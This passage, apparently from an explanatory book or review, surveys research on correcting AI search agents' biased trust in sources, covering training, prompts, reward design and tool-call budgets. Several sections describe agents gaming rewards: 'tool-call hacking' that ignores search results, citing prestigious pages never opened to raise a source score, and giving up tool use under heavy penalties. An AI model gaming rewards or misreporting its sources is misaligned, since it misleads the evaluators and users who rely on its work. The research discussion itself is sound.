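A developer whose agent trusts the wrong sources can change the agent's training, instructions or tools. Training is the first to consider because it can make an agent prefer some sources over others even when every training example is correct.

### How correct examples create a favorite

Song and colleagues found that agents favor certain shops over others with equally suitable products, and they also created such a preference on purpose. They invented three pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and gave three small models preference training on 5,000 pairs of responses. In each pair of responses, one picked the better of two products and the other picked the worse, and the researchers always marked the one that picked the better product as preferred. They varied only how often the better product carried the name of one particular shop,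 such as Kelto.

They then tested the models on products that met the user's requirements equally well. When the chosen shop had sold the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When it had done so in only 20%, they picked it 24% to 29% of the time. When the pairs were balanced, they had no preference.

The models learned to use Kelto's name because it usually pointed to the right answer, even though nobody had rewarded them for choosing Kelto itself. Developers therefore can't prevent source preferences just by having impartial people grade the responses.

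Training on balanced pairs can also weaken a preference a model already has. Before training, the three models picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they picked it 50% to 52% of the time. Training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product only 20% of the time reduced its share to between 18% and 25%, so it is easy to overcorrect.

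Balancing makes an agent choose worse if one source really is better. In the earlier example of two shops whose rugs are affordable 80% and 60% of the time, an agent that ignores the shop and picks each one half the time finds an affordable rug 70% of the time, while one that uses the shops' records does so 80% of the time. Balancing by deleting examples also leaves less data. If Amazon has the better product in 4,000 of 5,000 real examples, only 2,000 remain after balancing.

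### Filling in the missing price

Agents sometimes justified picking a favored shop by writing that it usually has low prices, though the listing gave no price. Song and colleagues therefore tested three changes that require no training. They added the same suitable price to both listings, told the model that a product's web address "has no relation whatsoever" to its price, or told it that the other shop is usually cheap. The table shows how often five models picked the product from the favored shop.

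| Model | No change | Price added to both | Told shop and price are unrelated | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, but Qwen3.5 still picked the favored shop nearly 94% of the time, so a missing price explains little of its preference. Telling the models that the shop was irrelevant to the price had almost no effect. Khan and colleagues found much the same when they told models not to favor any news source.

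Calling the other shop cheap worked better for three of the five models. However, this replaces one bias with another. The developer has to know which shop the agent disfavors, and if the claim is false, the agent could send users to an expensive shop. If the product page lists a price, letting the agent open the page and read it seems safer.

### Teaching a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues had found that models abandon a government agency's answer when they see a social media user's answer twice. To correct this, they trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as it would have answered without the repetition. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, to minimize

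loss = 0.2 · D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, student with repetition)

The teacher always sees each table once. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives the agency's date a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% when it sees each table once, but only 40% when the other table appears twice. The first D is 0 and the second is about 0.18, so training raises the 40% toward 70%. The first term keeps the student from changing its answers when no table is repeated.

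The 1,500 training pairs covered 12 invented people, places and other entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. Schuster and colleagues then tested the student model on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between an agency and a table without a source, the training and the instruction cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of the original. In conflicts between an agency and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

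This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers or rank the sources. But the student inherits the teacher's preferences, including bad ones. Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking of sources is right in every context. A student that learns to ignore repeated text might also ignore two sources that reached the same conclusion separately. The researchers tested only one small model, on two-option questions, so we don't know whether the training would help an agent that reads rewritten copies on the web.

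### Should a reliability label change the answer?

Some developers label each source, for example as "high trust" or "low trust". In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models use these labels by swapping high and low while keeping the evidence the same. In their view, a label should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but the text alone should decide whether a claim is true.

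The models adjusted their confidence and their requests for evidence as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons. But swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. Reinforcement learning raised this rate in Qwen3 8B from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, even though the labels were not part of the reward. Every training claim with a low-trust source was false, an accidental link like the one between Kelto and better products. That link may not have caused the increase, because the extra changes were mostly to or from "not enough information", and switches between true and false became rarer.

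Su and colleagues found that adding rewards for responding sensibly to trust labels didn't help. Training on each claim twice, with the labels swapped the second time but the correct verdict unchanged, worked somewhat better. It cut Qwen3 4B's rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test, and by 7% to 35% in four of six settings. It had no detectable effect on the 8B model.

Their rule is open to question. If two sources contradict each other and give no evidence, as with Sarah Kim's date of birth, a model can go only by their reliability. Declining to confirm a claim that rests only on poor sources also seems sensible. Su and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that labels can be wrong, outdated or tampered with. They acknowledge that other rules are defensible. A developer with carefully checked labels would have good reason to give them more weight.

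### Rewarding a productive search

Most reinforcement learning for search agents rewards only the final answer, so an agent that searched well and then made a mistake earns nothing. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used information foraging theory to design a reward for the search itself. Their method, InForage, scores each run as

R = β^max(0, T − 2) · (S + α · C)

S is the score for the final answer, C is the share of the needed pages that the agent found, and T is the number of steps. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1. α sets how much finding pages counts relative to answering correctly, and β shrinks the reward for every step after the second, since even the shortest search takes one step to search and one to answer.

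Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.9 and a question has four needed pages. An agent that finds three of them in five steps and answers correctly scores 0.729 × 1.375, or about 1.00. If it takes a sixth step to find the last page, its score drops to about 0.98. But if it would have answered wrongly without that page, stopping after five steps would have scored only 0.27. Training on this reward therefore teaches the agent a rough version of Charnov's rule for leaving a patch.

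To calculate C, Qian and Liu needed records of which pages each answer depends on. Annotators started from a single claim, searched the web and followed links between facts until they had at least four to combine into a question. They made 500 examples this way, and GPT-4o produced 20,000 more by imitating the process. All the pages dated from the first three months of 2025, so that models couldn't answer from memory.

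A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 41.0% exactly correct answers across eight sets of questions, compared with 35.6% for the best competing method with the same base model. Removing the reward for finding pages lowered the scores. Removing the penalty for extra steps also lowered them, except on Qian and Liu's own questions, which seem to need longer searches.

InForage rewards relevance rather than reliability. An agent earns credit for finding the pages someone used to write the question, and reading a content farm along the way adds only the usual penalty for taking a step. If one of those pages is wrong, the agent earns credit for finding it and for repeating its error. The penalty is also the same for every step, regardless of the resources the step uses.

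### Judging advisers before hearing them

*Epistemic Context Learning* describes a way to directly reward an agent for judging its sources well. The sources are other AI models, called peers. The agent sees how each peer answered several earlier questions before it reads their answers to a new one.

The researchers first trained small models by rewarding only correct final answers. To test whether the models had learned to use the peers' track records, the researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the one with the good record was wrong and the other was right. On mathematics questions, where Qwen2.5 3B could also read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on the records would have done much worse, so this one had mostly been judging the new answers.

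They then split the task into two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the peers' past answers, describes each peer and names the most reliable one. In the second, it reads those descriptions, the new question and the peers' new answers. A separate reward for naming the right peer applies only to the first stage. When the peers' reasoning was hidden, this setup raised accuracy on the same mathematics questions from 73.0% to 81.1%. Adding the reward without separating the stages lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the new answers and ignored the past ones.

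In a harder test, one peer was always right and three gave persuasive wrong answers. On 90 exam questions, Qwen3 4B, trained in two stages, got 90% right, while Qwen3 30B, which had neither this training nor track records, got 81%.

An agent that learns to trust peers by their track records becomes vulnerable when those records stop being a good guide. With the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 percentage points when the previously reliable peer gave a wrong answer. The researchers warn that an attacker could exploit this by compromising a trusted peer. Training also requires someone to know which peer is reliable, and in most of these experiments that peer was always right. A website that is right 90% of the time deserves less trust than a peer that is always right, so the same training could make agents overconfident in the website.

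### Rewarding better sources

Developers could also score the sources an agent cites. In *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, a language model rates each cited site from 1 to 10. Government agencies and top universities get 9 or 10, established news organizations 7 or 8, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's source score is the average over all the sites it cites.

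*DREAM* uses this score to evaluate reports, but an agent could easily exploit it if it were used as a training reward. A report that relies only on one excellent blog might score 3. If the agent adds two government pages that it never opened, each rated 10, the average rises to 7.7. *DREAM* separately checks whether each cited page supports its claim, which would catch false citations but not accurate ones that add nothing to the report.

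Agents already learn to earn rewards by calling search tools in the right format while ignoring the results in their reasoning. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. To counter it, they number each retrieved passage and have the agent state at every step whether the last results helped and which passages it used. A basic reward checks that the cited numbers exist, but an agent could pass this check without reading anything. They therefore also alter the cited evidence and reward the agent if its judgment changes accordingly, for example if it rates a damaged version of a useful passage as less useful.

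Two other methods try to connect an agent's answer to its evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for well-grounded citations, but only to runs with a correct final answer, so an agent can't make up for a wrong answer with good references. *SOAR* (2026) rewards agents when the source they say they relied on matches the evidence they used. Both could make agents more honest about their sources, but an agent can still rely on a bad page and accurately report that it did.

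In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide which of several specialist search services should receive a query. Part of its reward was a weighted average of the results' relevance and their sources' credibility, both scored by a language model. On queries that seemed to suit a specialist service but didn't, the trained model scored 0.918 out of 1 for placing relevant results near the top, compared with 0.490 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose by topic alone. The trained model had learned from experience when a specialist service is a poor choice. But the study measured only relevance, so its results don't show whether rewarding credibility led to more reliable sources.

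*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of copied pages. Researchers trained a model to score how well an answer handles its sources, including whether the sources are independent and how the answer resolves conflicts between them. The scoring model reproduced the correct judgment in 83.9% of test cases. The researchers then trained another model to answer from fixed search results, using these scores as the only reward. Its average grade from independent judges rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Because the search results were fixed, the model learned to weigh documents better but not to find better ones.

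### Putting a price on tool calls

Penalizing tool calls should discourage needless searches. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a test whose questions require several tools. A language model judged that the agents could have skipped or merged 68% of their calls without losing the evidence for their answers.

The simplest penalty for using a tool is a fixed amount per call, but *Translate-R1* (2026) points out that it discourages calls equally whether or not the model needs the tool. In that study, the tool was a translator, and the model knew some languages much better than others. One alternative was to penalize translation only after the model had answered correctly without it in a set number of attempts.

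Ye and colleagues instead give each training question its own budget. A language model takes a successful run, removes the unnecessary steps and counts what remains. The agent's score is then

score = value × [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))]

The value is 1 for a successful answer and a small partial credit for a failed one. The penalty u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the necessary evidence the agent never found. Repeated calls count twice. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how strongly u affects the score. With γ at 1, an agent that succeeds, finds all the evidence and uses exactly its budget scores 1. Going three calls over budget reduces that score to 0.62 if the budget is 3, but only to 0.85 if it is 10. Partial credit is small enough that a failure can never outscore a success.

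On GAIA, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, improved from 51.3% to 57.4% accuracy, while its calls per question fell from 10.7 to 5.2. For the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from runs that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which had ended in wrong answers. Just stating a budget in the prompt lowered that model's accuracy from 40.2% to 35.4% and slightly increased the number of calls it made.

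Penalizing tool calls too heavily can stop agents from using tools altogether. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that heavy penalties early in training may keep a model from learning when tools are useful. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect with an older method, which compares each run with the shortest correct one. Partway through training, the 27-billion-parameter model nearly stopped making calls. Their own method avoided this but still cut too many calls on simpler questions. On one set, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% at the most sparing setting.

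A developer selects that setting, either low or high effort, in the prompt. They might choose high effort for medical questions, as a crude way to account for the stakes. But high effort didn't always produce better answers, since the largest model was more accurate on GAIA with low effort.

Ye and colleagues charge the same for every kind of tool, while *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives each tool its own price, so a web search might cost 1 and a database 6. A run counts only if its total cost stays within the budget. Because tools and prices keep changing, the researchers consider it impractical to train a model on this goal directly. Instead, they use software that predicts the results of possible calls and guides the agent's choices as it works.

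### What each fix needs to know

The fixes differ mainly in what somebody has to know before using them.

| Fix | What someone must know | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved sites | Which sites are good on which subjects | Regular reviews | Goes stale and excludes good unknown sites |
| Balanced training pairs | Which item in each pair is better | Thousands of examples | Removes a preference that was justified |
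| Saying the other shop is cheap | Which shop the agent disfavors | Almost nothing | May be false |
| Training against repetition | Which texts are copies | One round of training | Keeps the model's other biases |
| Reward for finding expected pages | Which pages contain the answer | Recorded searches | Rewards relevant pages that are wrong |
| Reward for judging track records | Which source is reliable | Records of past answers | A trusted source goes wrong |
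| Reward for prestigious sources | How good each site's reputation is | A rating for every site | Agents cite famous names without reading them |
| Price on tool calls | How many calls a question needs | A budget for each question | Agents stop looking things up |

A list of approved sites is the easiest of these to understand and check. But a good site can change owners or become outdated, and a new one can't get onto the list until someone reviews it. A list therefore suits narrow jobs, such as looking up drug labels, better than open-ended research.

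Changing an agent's tools requires less knowledge about whom to trust. A tool like gget virus makes a good database easier to use, and picking at random among suitable tools spreads the risk when nobody knows which one is best. Instructions are the easiest to change, but whether they work depends on their wording. Anthropic's rules include specific warning signs. When agents were instructed to verify, asking them to look for new evidence worked better than asking them to be critical.

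For the woman's question about amoxicillin, the most useful training would probably reward an agent for comparing the evidence behind its sources and for noticing when pages share an origin. But the agent would first have to open both the FDA's label and the CDC's table, and it might not if its training had penalized every extra tool call.
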